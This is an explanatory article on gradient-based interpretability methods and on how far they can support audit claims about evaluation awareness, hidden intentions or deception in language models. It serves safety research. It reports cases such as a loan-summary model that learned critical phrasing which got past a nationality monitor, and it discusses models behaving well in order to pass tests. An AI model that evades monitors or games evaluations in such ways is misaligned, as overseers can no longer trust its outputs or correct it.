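# When gradients mislead about what an AI model represents or intends

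## What a gradient measures and what claims about a model require

Gradient-based interpretability methods are used to find which parts of a neural network matter to its output. They all use the gradient, which is the rate at which an output number changes when an input, or a number inside the network, changes by a very small amount. In computer vision, gradients are used to make "saliency maps", pictures that mark the pixels to which a classifier's output is most sensitive. Gradients are now also used in safety audits of language models. In the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a safety report from April 2026, Anthropic describes using them to identify causally important features inside the model. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduces the Jacobian lens, which averages gradients over many texts to list words that a model is disposed to say.

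Readers of such results want to know whether a model has noticed that it is being tested, whether it is hiding an intention, or whether it knows something that it leaves out of its answer. A gradient is a rate of change at one point. Using it to support a claim about any of these requires an argument, which depends on exactly what the gradient measures and what the claim means.

### From text to probabilities

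A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes how the transformer, the standard design, computes these probabilities. The model first looks up a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each token in the text. In GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model, each embedding has 768 numbers. The embedding is the starting value of the residual stream, the running vector at each text position that every layer reads from and adds to. Attention heads bring in information from earlier positions, and feedforward blocks transform the information already at each position. Any vector the network computes along the way is called an activation, such as the residual stream at some layer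 or the output of one head.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the residual stream by a fixed matrix to get one raw score, called a logit, for each token. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities by raising e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of them all. Suppose that only two tokens could follow "The Colosseum is in": "Rome", with a logit of 5, and "Paris", with a logit of 3. The powers are about 148.4 and 20.1, so "Rome" gets 88% and "Paris" 12%. Logits of 105 and 103 would give the same percentages, because only the difference between the logits affects the result.

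That gap, the logit difference, is a common choice when researchers need to boil a model's output down to a single number. Gradient methods do need one. Call it M. (Which number to choose is a problem of its own, and a bad choice can spoil everything after it.)

### Gradient, Jacobian and gradient times input

For a function of one variable, the gradient is the slope. For example, M(a) = a² has slope 2 at a = 1, so increasing a by 0.01 increases M by about 0.02, from 1 to 1.0201. An activation in a real model has hundreds or thousands of numbers, so its gradient is a vector with one such slope for each number.

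A Jacobian is the same thing for several outputs at once. Let an activation have two numbers, a₁ = 2 and a₂ = 1, and let there be two outputs, y₁ = a₁a₂ and y₂ = a₁ + 3a₂. The Jacobian at that point is a table with a row for each output and a column for each input:

| | per unit of a₁ | per unit of a₂ |
|---|---|---|
| y₁ | 1 | 2 |
| y₂ | 1 | 3 |

If a₂ goes up by 0.01, y₁ goes up by 0.02 and y₂ by 0.03. In a language model, the inputs might be the residual stream at a middle layer and the outputs the residual stream at the last layer, which determines the logits. For GPT-2 Small, this gives a 768 by 768 table.

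Training uses gradients to measure how the error changes with the network's weights, and then adjusts the weights. Here the weights stay fixed, and the gradient measures how M changes with the activations. Backpropagation computes both kinds of gradient. It starts at the output and works back towards the input, giving the rate for every activation it passes in a single backward pass.

Multiplying a gradient by the size of a change gives a first-order estimate of the effect, which is how much M would change if the network were linear with that slope. The simplest such product is gradient times input, which multiplies each number in an input embedding by its gradient and sums the results. Ferrando and colleagues describe this as the step from sensitivity to importance. Suppose one part of a network has a gradient of 5 and a current value of 0, and another has a gradient of 0.5 and a value of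 8. The gradient alone ranks the inactive part higher, but the products are 0 and 4, which rank the active part higher. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) draw the same distinction in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*. They explain that a gradient picks out the directions in an activation that could do most to cause a given completion, while an attribution picks out those that did, because attribution also requires a direction to be active.

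Gradient times input implicitly compares a value with zero, because it multiplies the gradient by the whole value. For M(a) = a² at a = 3, the gradient is 6, so the estimated drop in M from setting a to zero is 6 × 3 = 18. The actual drop is 9.

### Activation patching and its first-order estimate

Activation patching changes an activation and measures the effect instead of estimating it. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates the method with two prompts. The experimenter runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its activations, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in" and overwrites the activation at one chosen location with the saved one. The later layers compute from the overwritten activation, and the experimenter measures how far the logits move from "Rome" towards "Paris". The experimenter repeats this for every location of interest.

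The second prompt makes the experiment more precise because it determines which information changes. The crudest form of ablation sets an activation to zero, which removes everything the activation carries, including that the sentence is in English, that it states a fact about a location, and that the landmark is the Colosseum. Patching from the Louvre sentence changes only the landmark, and patching from an Italian version of the Colosseum sentence would change the language instead.

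If researchers copy an activation from a run that shows a behaviour into one that does not, and the behaviour appears, that activation was sufficient to restore it. Copying in the other direction tests whether the activation was necessary, and neither result implies the other.

In *Attribution Patching*, Nanda gives GPT-2 Small the prompt "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", which the model completes with "Mary". In a contrasting prompt, Mary gives the bag and the answer is "John". Nanda patched the residual stream from the first run into the second, one layer and one position at a time, and measured the effect on M, the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". In the early layers, only patches at the position of the giver's name changed M. Around layers 7 and 8, the effect moved to the last position, where the model produces its answer. The patches show where the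 model holds information about the giver, but not what it computes from that information.

In the notation of Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, a is the activation in the run under study and a + δ its replacement from the other run. Activation patching measures

$$\Delta = M(a+\delta) - M(a).$$

Attribution patching is the first-order estimate of the same quantity:

$$\hat{\Delta} = \nabla_a M \cdot \delta,$$

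where ∇ₐM is the gradient of M at a, and the dot means multiplying the two vectors number by number and adding up.

Go back to M(a) = a² and let the patch move a from 1 to 3, so that δ = 2. The real change is 9 − 1 = 8. The gradient at the starting point is 2, and the estimate is 2 × 2 = 4, half the real change. Other moves on the same curve come out like this:

| Move | Gradient at the start | First-order estimate | Real change |
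|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1.1 | 2 | 0.2 | 0.21 |
| 1 to 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 1 to 3 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| 3 to 1 | 6 | −12 | −8 |

For the smallest step, the estimate is nearly right. For the longer steps it is too low, because the slope rises from 2 to 6 on the way to 3 while the estimate uses only the starting slope. In the reverse direction, between the same two points on the same curve, the estimate overshoots. The calculus is correct in every row, but a gradient is exact for very small changes, and patches are usually larger.

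### Why auditors use gradients anyway

Researchers use attribution patching to save computation. As Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) explain in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, patching each of a model's N components takes N interventions on every prompt, while attribution patching estimates all N effects from one backward pass.

Nanda compares the compute each method needs on GPT-2 XL, a larger sibling of GPT-2 Small. The model has 1,200 attention heads, 25 in each of its 48 layers, so patching every head at every position of a 100-token prompt takes 120,000 forward runs. Attribution patching takes one forward run on each of the two prompts plus a backward pass, which needs about as much compute as two forward runs. The total is equivalent to about four forward runs, a saving of a factor of 30,000. Patching single neurons would take far more runs. In *AtP*, Kramár,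 Lieberum and colleagues (2024) count 2.7 billion combinations of neuron and position in the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla for one prompt of 1,024 tokens, and researchers usually want an effect averaged over many prompts.

Audits can also involve too many components to test one by one. Dupre la Tour and Mossing, at OpenAI, wanted to know what inside a model produced its misaligned answers. They used a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that breaks an activation down into a large stock of directions, typically 2 million in their work. Testing the removal of each direction would have taken a separate forward run, so they computed first-order estimates of the effects instead. They kept the 100 directions with the largest scores and tested those by adding them to, or subtracting them from, the activations while a model wrote new answers. Kramár and colleagues also recommend using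 the gradient as a filter first, then running real patching on what remains, a step they call verification.

Because only components that the filter ranks highly reach the second stage, the audit doesn't reveal when the filter has ranked a component too low. Ranking a component too high only wastes one run.

### Four claims about a model

Suppose auditors give a model a safety test and record what they learned. They might write that the model's activations contain information marking the prompt as a test, that this information changed the answer, that the model could have reported the information, or that the model behaved well in order to pass. It is easy to go from one of these claims to the next without new evidence. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, describe this as a recurring pattern in published work, where correlational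 evidence is presented in causal language.

An activation carries information about a fact if one can predict the fact better with the activation than without it. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a pulse, which carries information about excitement. A nurse can tell an agitated patient from a calm one by feeling the wrist, whether or not the patient ever uses their own pulse. The matching evidence for a model is a probe, a small classifier that researchers train to read the fact off the activations and then test on texts not used in training. Most probes are linear, meaning that they compute only one weighted sum, so that they detect information that is already easy to read. The signal leaving the retina contains the identity of the object in view, but only much further processing makes it easy to read. Baker and colleagues therefore distinguish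 carrying information from carrying it in a usable format. In an example from Joshi and colleagues, a probe that predicts from one layer whether a model will refuse a request supports the claim that refusal is decodable from that layer, but not that the layer computes refusal. Some other concept in an earlier layer might drive both the activations and the refusal.

Saying that the information affects the output is a stronger claim. *Representation in large language models* (2025) quotes the philosopher Jacqueline Harding, who treats this as a separate condition. In addition to an Information Criterion, she sets a Use Criterion, which requires that the system use the information to perform its task. A driver sees both the fuel gauge and a billboard, but only the gauge explains why she pulls in at the next petrol station. We could test this by changing the gauge reading and keeping everything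 else the same. Testing a model similarly requires altering the information inside the network, holding the rest fixed, and comparing outputs.

Such a result applies only to the kind of prompts on which researchers tested the change. If an edit raises the refusal rate across a set of prompts, it affects refusal on prompts of that kind, on average. Joshi and colleagues distinguish this from asking which change would have produced a refusal on the one prompt where a jailbreak succeeded. People writing incident reports usually want to answer the second question, and because an average over other prompts doesn't answer it, researchers have to test the edit on that transcript.

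Claiming that a model could report information requires more than showing that the model uses it. Most people can ride a bicycle, but few can explain how they keep their balance. A correct answer to a direct question is not enough evidence either, because the answer may not depend on the fact it describes. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a model may call itself a transformer-based language model because it learned the phrase in training, without the answer depending on its actual architecture. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) follows that work in setting four conditions. The report must be accurate. It must be grounded, so that a different internal state would have led to a different report. The state must influence the report inside the network, which rules out a model that infers its state from odd passages in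 its own earlier text. Finally, the report must come from a representation of the state as a state, so an impulse to say "love" that simply produces the word "love" does not count. Researchers test for grounding by injecting a state into the activations while keeping the visible text the same. The last condition is much harder to test experimentally.

*All Quiet on the Neural Front* (Ferrara, 2026) describes a case in which some of these claims are true and others are false. Ferrara took a direction in the residual stream that separates descriptions of pain from descriptions of neighbouring states such as sadness and fear, and added it to open-weight models while they worked on neutral tasks. A linear probe distinguished injected pain from injected sadness with 98% to 100% accuracy, so the information was present. The direction also affected behaviour. When Qwen2.5-32B had to choose between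 deleting a user's photographs and turning on a desk lamp, it chose deletion 80% to 83% of the time with the pain direction added, but only 16% to 29% of the time with the sadness direction. Yet when asked what had changed, the model did not name pain in any of 2,880 trials. In two smaller models, a lightweight add-on trained for the purpose learned to report the state correctly on every held-out task. "Could report it" can therefore mean either that a model reports the state when asked or that it could learn to, and this evidence counts against the first and for the second.

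The claim that a model is aiming at something requires yet another kind of evidence. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) gives the example of a dog that whines at the door as if it needed to go out, and then plays in the garden. The owner was misled, but the dog may have learned only that whining opens doors, much as an opossum plays dead without any view about what the predator will conclude. A poker player who bluffs, by contrast, acts on what she expects her opponent to believe, and would play the hand differently against another opponent. The way to tell which kind of case the dog is would be to change the circumstances, for example by making the owner openly sceptical and seeing whether the dog keeps whining.

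Good behaviour is weak evidence of what a model's objective is. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) notes that a system with the wrong objective may still behave helpfully, because helpful behaviour serves that objective too. Bad behaviour can be just as ambiguous. Smith and colleagues discuss a model whose training rewarded it for favouring loan applicants of certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality in its summaries. The model came to describe applicants from the disfavoured groups in more critical language, which got past the monitor. It may have been planning to conceal something, or training may have reinforced a habit of phrasing. Smith and colleagues think a habit is more likely because the training was so narrow, but that only further investigation could tell. One could, for instance,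 tell the model that the monitor is gone. If the critical language continued, that would suggest a habit, since the model should then drop any plan to get past the monitor.

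## Choosing the output score and the comparison point

Before computing a gradient, an analyst must reduce the model's output to the single number M. Most attribution methods also need a baseline, a reference input or activation that stands for the absence of whatever might have caused the output. Software libraries supply defaults, so an analyst can easily make both choices without noticing. *Explanations of Large Language Models Explain Language Representations in the Brain* (2025), for example, uses the raw logit of the next word in a story as its score for integrated gradients and leaves the baseline at the library's default. Either choice can change which words or components appear important, even though the model stays the same.

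### Logit, log-probability or logit difference

The simplest score is the logit of one token, but the probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (Srinivas and Fleuret, 2020) bases a general objection on this. Adding the same function g of the input to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged for every possible input, but it adds the gradient of g to the gradient of each logit. Because g can be any function, two models that give identical answers can have very different logit gradients.

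Suppose an activation has two numbers, a₁ = 1 and a₂ = 1. In model A, the logit of "Rome" is 5a₁ and the logit of "Paris" is 3a₁, which gives the same probabilities as in the Colosseum example, 88% and 12%. Model B adds 10a₂ to both logits, which raises them to 15 and 13 but leaves the probabilities unchanged.

| Score | Gradient in model A | Gradient in model B |
|---|---|---|
| Logit of "Rome" | (5, 0) | (5, 10) |
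| Logit of "Rome" minus logit of "Paris" | (2, 0) | (2, 0) |
| Log-probability of "Rome" | (0.24, 0) | (0.24, 0) |

An analyst who differentiated the logit of "Rome" would conclude that a₂ matters twice as much as a₁ in model B, although a₂ has no effect on any probability. The logit difference avoids this error because the added term cancels in the subtraction. It also cancels in the log-probability, whose gradient is

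$$\nabla \log p_i = \nabla z_i - \sum_j p_j \nabla z_j,$$

where zᵢ is the logit of token i and pᵢ its probability. The probabilities add up to 1, so the sum subtracts exactly one copy of the gradient of g.

*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) describes an image classifier, VGG19, that was deliberately altered to contain such a shared term. Heatmaps based on the altered model's logits highlight the upper left corner of the picture, more or less regardless of the class, while heatmaps based on its probabilities are unchanged. *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) argues that two ordinary training runs could also produce models with equal outputs and very different logit gradients, but leaves open how often this happens.

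The logit gradients of ordinary image classifiers often look sensible. Srinivas and Fleuret hypothesized that this is because a logit also tracks how typical an image is of its class, which is separate from how the network chooses between classes. They trained some networks to strengthen this property and one to weaken it, then deleted the pixels that each network's gradients ranked as least relevant. The gradients of the strengthened networks were better at identifying pixels that the classifier could do without. They even identified an ordinary network's dispensable pixels better than that network's own gradients did, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that a logit gradient shows how a network decides. Srinivas and Fleuret advise against using logit gradients for interpretability.

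Switching to probabilities creates a different problem by shrinking the gradient. With two candidate tokens, the gradient of the log-probability of "Rome" equals the gradient of the logit difference multiplied by the probability of "Paris". When that probability is 12%, a slope of 2 shrinks to 0.24. If the logits were 7 apart instead of 2, "Paris" would have a probability of 0.09%, and the same slope would shrink to about 0.002. Srinivas and Fleuret note that noise can easily swamp such small gradients. They also show that a small, rapid oscillation can distort the gradient of any score. Adding 0.001 × sin(10,000x) to the loss changes it by at most 0.001, but can change its slope by 10.

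The experimental results are mixed as well. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) reports that, on image classifiers, methods that integrate gradients did better with logits than with probabilities, while results for plain gradient methods fluctuated between the two. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) trained text classifiers to rely on inserted tokens and checked whether attribution methods ranked those tokens first. They found that the choice between logits and probabilities, like the choice of baseline, could significantly affect a method's performance.

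For a question about two particular answers, the logit difference is usually the best choice, because a shared term cannot distort it and it does not shrink as the model becomes confident. *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) uses it as the target for all the gradient methods it compares. However, the logit difference can miss changes that affect both answers. Suppose the logits are 5 for "Rome", 3 for "Paris" and 2 for a third token, "the". If an intervention lowers both city logits by 4, the difference between them is still 2, but the probability of "Rome" falls from 84% to 26% and the model will most likely write "the". *Matryoshka Attribution* also notes that a logit difference has no upper limit, so a few very large values can hide poor results elsewhere in an average. The paper therefore also counts how often the right answer beats the alternative.

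An auditor studying a refusal should compare it with the answer the model would otherwise have given, and report the probabilities of both next to the attribution.

### Integrated gradients

The baseline determines what an attribution compares the input with. Gradient times input and attribution patching also make a comparison, but they use only the slope at a single point. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, proposed averaging the slope along the whole way from the baseline x′ to the input x. The integrated gradient of input number i is

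$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial M\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha .$$

As α goes from 0 to 1, the point inside the brackets moves in a straight line from the baseline to the input. The integral is the average slope along that line, and the factor in front is how far input i moves.

For M(a) = a², a move from 1 to 3 changes the output by 8, but the first-order estimate was 4. The slope 2a averages 4 between those points, so the integrated gradient is 2 × 4 = 8. A computer approximates the integral by averaging the slope at several steps. Taking the slope at the end of each of 4 equal steps gives 9, and 20 steps give 8.2. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually came within 5%, though a translation model needed 100 to 1,000. Each step requires another gradient computation, which becomes slow in large models.

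It is possible to check the approximation because of a property called completeness. The integrated gradients of all the inputs add up to the difference between the output at the input and at the baseline:

$$\sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i(x) = M(x) - M(x').$$

If the scores don't add up to the change in output, the analyst needs more steps. Completeness also gives each score the same unit as the output, so a score of 0.3 accounts for 0.3 units of the change.

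Sundararajan and colleagues argued for their method from general principles because they didn't trust the available experiments. One common test deletes the pixels with the highest scores and measures how far the output drops. But the output could drop simply because the damaged picture is unlike anything in the training data. They reasoned that people blame a cause by comparing what happened with what would have happened without it, so an attribution method needs a baseline for comparison.

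They then required that if an input and its baseline differ in one feature and give different outputs, that feature must get some credit. Plain gradients fail this requirement. For example, a function that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat has a gradient of zero at x = 2, although its output there is 1 higher than at the baseline of 0. The integrated gradient is 1 because the path from the baseline crosses the rising part. The method can still fail in practice when the path is flat for most of its length.

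They also required that two networks computing the same function get the same attributions, even if the networks are built differently. Integrated gradients meet this requirement, but whether two networks compute the same function depends on M. Models A and B above compute the same function if M is the logit difference, but not if M is the logit of "Rome".

Integrated gradients follow a straight line from baseline to input, though any path between them gives complete attributions. Sundararajan and colleagues proved that the straight line is the only single path that always gives equal credit to two inputs with equal values and interchangeable roles, but averaging over several paths can do this too. For example, if the output is the smaller of x₁ and x₂, the baseline is (0, 0) and the input is (1, 3), integrated gradients give all the credit to x₁. A method from the economics of cost sharing,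 which switches the inputs on one at a time and averages over every order, gives x₁ and x₂ half each. Sundararajan and colleagues call the preference for one result over the other "somewhat subjective".

### One output and several baselines

Suppose a model refuses a prompt only if it both looks like a test and asks for something dangerous. Let x₁ = 1 if the prompt looks like a test, let x₂ = 1 if the request is dangerous, and let the output score be f = x₁x₂. For a prompt with both properties, f is 1. Which of the two caused the refusal?

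The slope of f with respect to x₁ is x₂, and the slope with respect to x₂ is x₁. If the path starts from (0, 0), both inputs rise together from 0 to 1 and each slope averages 0.5, so each input gets a credit of 0.5. If the path starts from (1, 0), x₁ does not change, so it gets no credit. The slope with respect to x₂ is 1 along the whole path, so x₂ gets all the credit. If the path starts from (0, 1), x₁ gets all the credit instead.

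| Baseline | f at the baseline | Credit to x₁ (looks like a test) | Credit to x₂ (dangerous request) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| (1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| (2, 0) | 0 | −0.5 | 1.5 |

Each row is correct for the comparison it makes. The danger of the request explains the whole refusal when the comparison is a harmless prompt that also looks like a test, and the appearance of a test explains all of it when the comparison is an equally dangerous prompt that doesn't look like one. We can't tell whether "the model refused because it recognised a test" is true without knowing the comparison. The last row can't be interpreted this way for a yes-or-no property, but activations can take values other than 0 and 1, so a baseline beyond the input can make their contribution negative.

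Completeness doesn't help choose between the rows, since the credits add up to 1 in all of them. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline where the output is close to zero, but all four baselines meet that condition. They add that the baseline should carry no signal at all, which would favour (0, 0) here. Even with that baseline, the credits don't predict the effect of removing one cause, since setting x₁ to 0 lowers f by 1 rather than by x₁'s credit of 0.5.

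The effect is just as visible with images. *Frequency-Aware Model Parameter Explorer* (Yavari, Mohamadi et al., 2025) cites earlier work by Sturmfels and others in which integrated gradients emphasised entirely different regions of the same picture depending on whether the baseline was black, white, blurred or random noise, all individually reasonable choices.

### Zero can be arbitrary

Zero may only reflect how someone happened to encode the data, even though it looks like a natural way to represent the absence of a signal. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) showed this in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*. They trained a network to recognise handwritten digits, with pixel values from 0 for black to 1 for white. They then made a second network for the same images with 1 subtracted from every pixel, and adjusted the first layer's biases (the constants it adds) to cancel the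 shift. The two networks have the same weights and give the same answer for every digit.

Suppose a neuron has weight 2, bias 0 and a pixel input of 0.5, so its output is 2 × 0.5 + 0 = 1. After the shift, the pixel is −0.5 and the bias is 2, so the output is still 2 × (−0.5) + 2 = 1. The gradient is 2 in both cases, but gradient times input changes from 1 to −1. Integrated gradients with a baseline of zero give the same contradictory values. If the baseline is instead a black pixel, which is 0 before the shift and −1 after it, they give 1 both times. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) lists the general rule that shifting the input and the baseline together, and adjusting the model to match, leaves the attributions unchanged.

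A black baseline protects only against uniform shifts. When Kindermans and colleagues added a checkerboard pattern to every image and again cancelled it in the biases, the checkerboard appeared in the heatmaps. They then calculated a shift that made a hand-drawn cat appear as the explanation for a digit, both with gradient times input and with integrated gradients from either baseline. Anyone looking at that heatmap would notice the cat, but they warn that it is unclear how anyone would catch a similar distortion in a language model, where there is no picture to inspect.

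The constant would drop out if the baseline were another real image, because that image would contain the same checkerboard. This is a good reason to prefer baselines that go through the same processing as the input.

### Baselines for language models

The usual options for text make quite different comparisons.

| Baseline | What the attribution can explain |
|---|---|
| Zero embeddings | How the output differs from the output for vectors that no text produces |
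| Padding tokens | How it differs from the output for filler of the same length |
| Mask tokens | How it differs from the output with the words hidden |
| Average embedding | How it differs from the output for words with no particular identity |
| Same template, user's text replaced | What the user's text contributed |
| Matched prompt | What one changed fact contributed |

Sundararajan and colleagues used zero embeddings as the baseline for text. They admitted that these are not a valid input, but argued that training tends to give unimportant words short embedding vectors, so a zero vector would represent a word with no importance. Their attributions for a translation model looked reasonable, matching "morgen" mostly with "morning". *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?* (2020) reports that integrated gradients showed no discernible pattern, and gives the zero baseline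 as the probable reason.

Padding is the filler that brings texts in a batch to equal length. *Sequential Integrated Gradients* (2023) argues that the padding embedding is untrained and could by chance lie close to that of a meaningful word. *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* (2024) suggests instead that training may have changed the embedding. Both papers recommend using the mask token as the comparison point, which models such as BERT see during training in place of hidden words. For inputs of 100 tokens, the model's output was 0.07 with masks and 1.12 with padding, so masks came much closer to the recommended zero. For a single token, the outputs were 1.36 and 1.40, neither close to zero.

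Mask tokens make sense as a comparison point only for a model that has learned to treat them as missing information. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) uses them for a language model trained to fill in masked tokens. Autoregressive models, which write text one token after another and include most chat models, have not learned to treat any token this way. According to the paper, zero embeddings and padding are both unfamiliar inputs for these models.

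Using an average embedding as the baseline avoids the special tokens. Aghababaei, Nikadon and colleagues (2025) include the average of all RoBERTa's input embeddings among the baselines they test in *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers*. Bau Lab's *Week 7*, a course page on attribution, describes such a baseline as a "typical" input, but the average of thousands of word vectors may not resemble any word.

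Chat prompts also contain a template, with markers that show where each turn begins. *Real Images, Worse Judgments* (2026), which studies models that take both text and images, keeps the template in its baseline but replaces the user's text with padding and the image with a black one. Integrated gradients multiply by the difference between baseline and input, so everything that stays the same gets zero credit. That is fine if the question concerns the user's text, but the zero is not evidence that the template had no influence.

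A matched prompt comes closest to answering the question most auditors have. To study evaluation awareness, an analyst might pair a request introduced as a test with the same request introduced as coming from a real customer, keeping the number of tokens equal so that each token has a counterpart. The attributions then divide up the difference between the model's two outputs. Both ends of the path are ordinary text, although the points in between are still mixtures that no text produces. If the analyst scores the input tokens, all the credit must go to the changed words, so the method is useful when applied to components inside the network instead. Arora and colleagues apply integrated gradients in this way, multiplying each component's change between two prompts by its average gradient on the path between them.

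A matched prompt supports a claim about only one contrast. If the two introductions also differ in politeness, the attribution cannot separate the effect of politeness from the effect of mentioning a test. Sarpong and Commey (2026) survey the field in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* and conclude that no attribution method is free of assumptions. They want every study to state its reference point and the quantity it attributes.

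### What the impossibility theorem rules out

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022; published in PNAS in 2024) proves that we can't generally conclude from a positive attribution that more of the feature would raise the output, or from a zero that the feature makes no difference. The result covers integrated gradients and SHAP, a popular method based on game theory.

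An example with one input shows why. Let the baseline be 0 and the input be 1. The straight function f(x) = x rises from 0 to 1 between them. A bent function rises from 0 to 1.1 at x = 0.9, then falls with a slope of −1, passing through 1 at x = 1. Completeness requires an attribution of 1 − 0 = 1 for both functions. But a small increase in x from 1 raises the straight function and lowers the bent one. No rule that uses only the attribution can distinguish the two functions, but their gradients at x = 1, which are 1 and −1, do.

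The theorem assumes that the method is complete and linear. Linear here means that if a model adds up separate functions of its features, each feature's score depends only on its own function. The theorem also assumes that the feature can vary continuously around its present value, and that the baseline includes values outside the neighbourhood that the question concerns. The class of possible models must include functions that agree inside the neighbourhood but differ outside it. Ordinary neural networks of moderate size meet this requirement.

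Under these assumptions, Bilodeau and colleagues consider any rule that uses a feature's attribution to decide between two kinds of local behaviour, such as "the output depends on this feature" and "it does not". They show that

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}.$$

A rule's sensitivity is its guaranteed chance of detecting a dependence when there is one, and its specificity is its guaranteed chance of reporting none when there is none. If a rule's sensitivity is at least 90%, then for some model without the dependence it raises a false alarm at least 90% of the time. Random guessing that reports a dependence 90% of the time would give equally good guarantees.

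Integrated gradients satisfy completeness and linearity, and the theorem shows that satisfying them doesn't answer the local question. So Sarpong and Commey aren't quite right to describe the theorem as showing that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once.

These guarantees concern the worst model in the class, which training may never produce, so Bilodeau and colleagues also tested trained networks. They trained ten on each of five tabular datasets and three image datasets, then varied single features by up to 10% of their range and recorded how the output changed. Integrated gradients and SHAP performed close to random guessing in almost every case. Plain gradients sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but were also close to guessing on images. None of the networks was a language model, so how often the failure occurs in language models remains an open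 question.

The theorem does not affect several kinds of evidence. Integrated gradients still add up to the total change in output between baseline and input, a property called completeness. For a small enough change, Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the plain gradient can perfectly separate features that affect the output from features that don't. For larger changes, they recommend stating the task precisely and running the model on the changed inputs. If the output never changes faster than the features do, they calculate that about 20,000 runs would be enough to detect whether changing ten features by 5% can move the output by more than 1%, with over 90% sensitivity and no false alarms. The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of features, so searching all the directions in an activation this way is infeasible. Activation patching takes little compute because it tests only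 one particular change.

Arora and colleagues reply that the theorem does not apply to Matryoshka Attribution, which learns a score for each component. Each training step picks a random number k, leaves the k highest-scoring components mostly unchanged, and mostly replaces the others with their values from a matched prompt. It then adjusts the scores so that the model better preserves its original answer. Only the order of the scores matters, so they don't have to add up to a particular total, and the training optimises the task directly, as Bilodeau and colleagues had asked. After a single training step, the expected scores would equal a weighted form of integrated gradients, so any improvement over that must come from later steps. Matryoshka Attribution scored 5.6 on a public benchmark for locating the components behind a behaviour, against 1.95 for the runner-up.

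A method can still fail when the theorem does not apply to it. The benchmark result is good evidence that the chosen components can preserve a logit difference when the other components take their values from the matched prompt. The benchmark does not test whether slightly strengthening one of the chosen components would raise the output.

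## Real causes that a small gradient hides

Kramár and colleagues found two common ways for attribution patching to give an important component of a language model a score near zero, so that nobody goes on to patch it. In saturation, the function is nearly flat where the analyst takes the gradient, although a larger change would affect the output. In cancellation, the component affects the output by two opposing routes, and a small error in the estimate for one route removes most of the total.

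### Saturation in an attention head

An attention head takes information from earlier positions in proportion to their attention weights. To compute the weights, it multiplies a vector at the current position, the query, with a vector at each position it can read from, the key. This gives one score per position, and a softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. With only two positions, the weight w on the first depends on the gap g between the two scores:

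$$w = \frac{1}{1+e^{-g}}, \qquad \frac{dw}{dg} = w(1-w).$$

At a gap of 8, the weight is 0.9997 and the slope is about 0.0003. If patching in the query from another prompt moves the gap to −2, the first-order estimate of the change in weight is the slope times −10, a drop of about 0.003. The weight actually falls to 0.12, a drop of 0.88, which is about 260 times the estimate. Backpropagation multiplies the slopes along a route together, so the near-zero slope here shrinks the estimated effect of the query, the key and everything earlier that acts through them.

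| Move of the gap | Slope at the start | First-order estimate | Real change in weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 to −2 | 0.0003 | −0.003 | −0.88 |
| −2 to 8 | 0.105 | 1.05 | 0.88 |
| 8 to −8 | 0.0003 | −0.005 | −0.999 |

Starting from the other prompt gives a decent estimate in the second row, because the function is not flat at −2. In the third row both ends are flat, so swapping the prompts doesn't help. Integrated gradients help because the path from 8 to −8 crosses the steep part in the middle. Averaging the slope at the end of each of five equal steps gives an estimate of −0.95.

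### Effects that nearly cancel

A component's output stays in the residual stream, so it can change the logits both directly and indirectly, by altering what later layers compute. Later layers sometimes compensate for a change in an earlier one, and then the direct and indirect effects have opposite signs.

Suppose that replacing a component changes M by +5 directly and by −4.5 through one later layer, for a real total of 0.5. The direct route is nearly linear, so the gradient approximately matches its effect. The later layer is nonlinear, and suppose the gradient estimate of its effect is −4.95, an error of 10%. The estimated total is then 5 − 4.95 = 0.05, a tenth of the real effect. An error of the same size in the other direction would have given an estimate of 0.95, which would do little harm because a patch would correct it.

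Neither route has a small gradient here, so looking for flat functions wouldn't reveal the problem.

If the real effects had been +5 and −5, activation patching would also have shown no effect. Kramár and colleagues use activation patching as their standard for comparison and accept this limitation: it measures only a small effect for a component when later components compensate for its loss. Effects can also cancel between prompts. A component that raises M by 2 on half the prompts and lowers it by 2 on the other half has an average effect of zero, so Kramár and colleagues take the absolute value of each prompt's gradient estimate before averaging.

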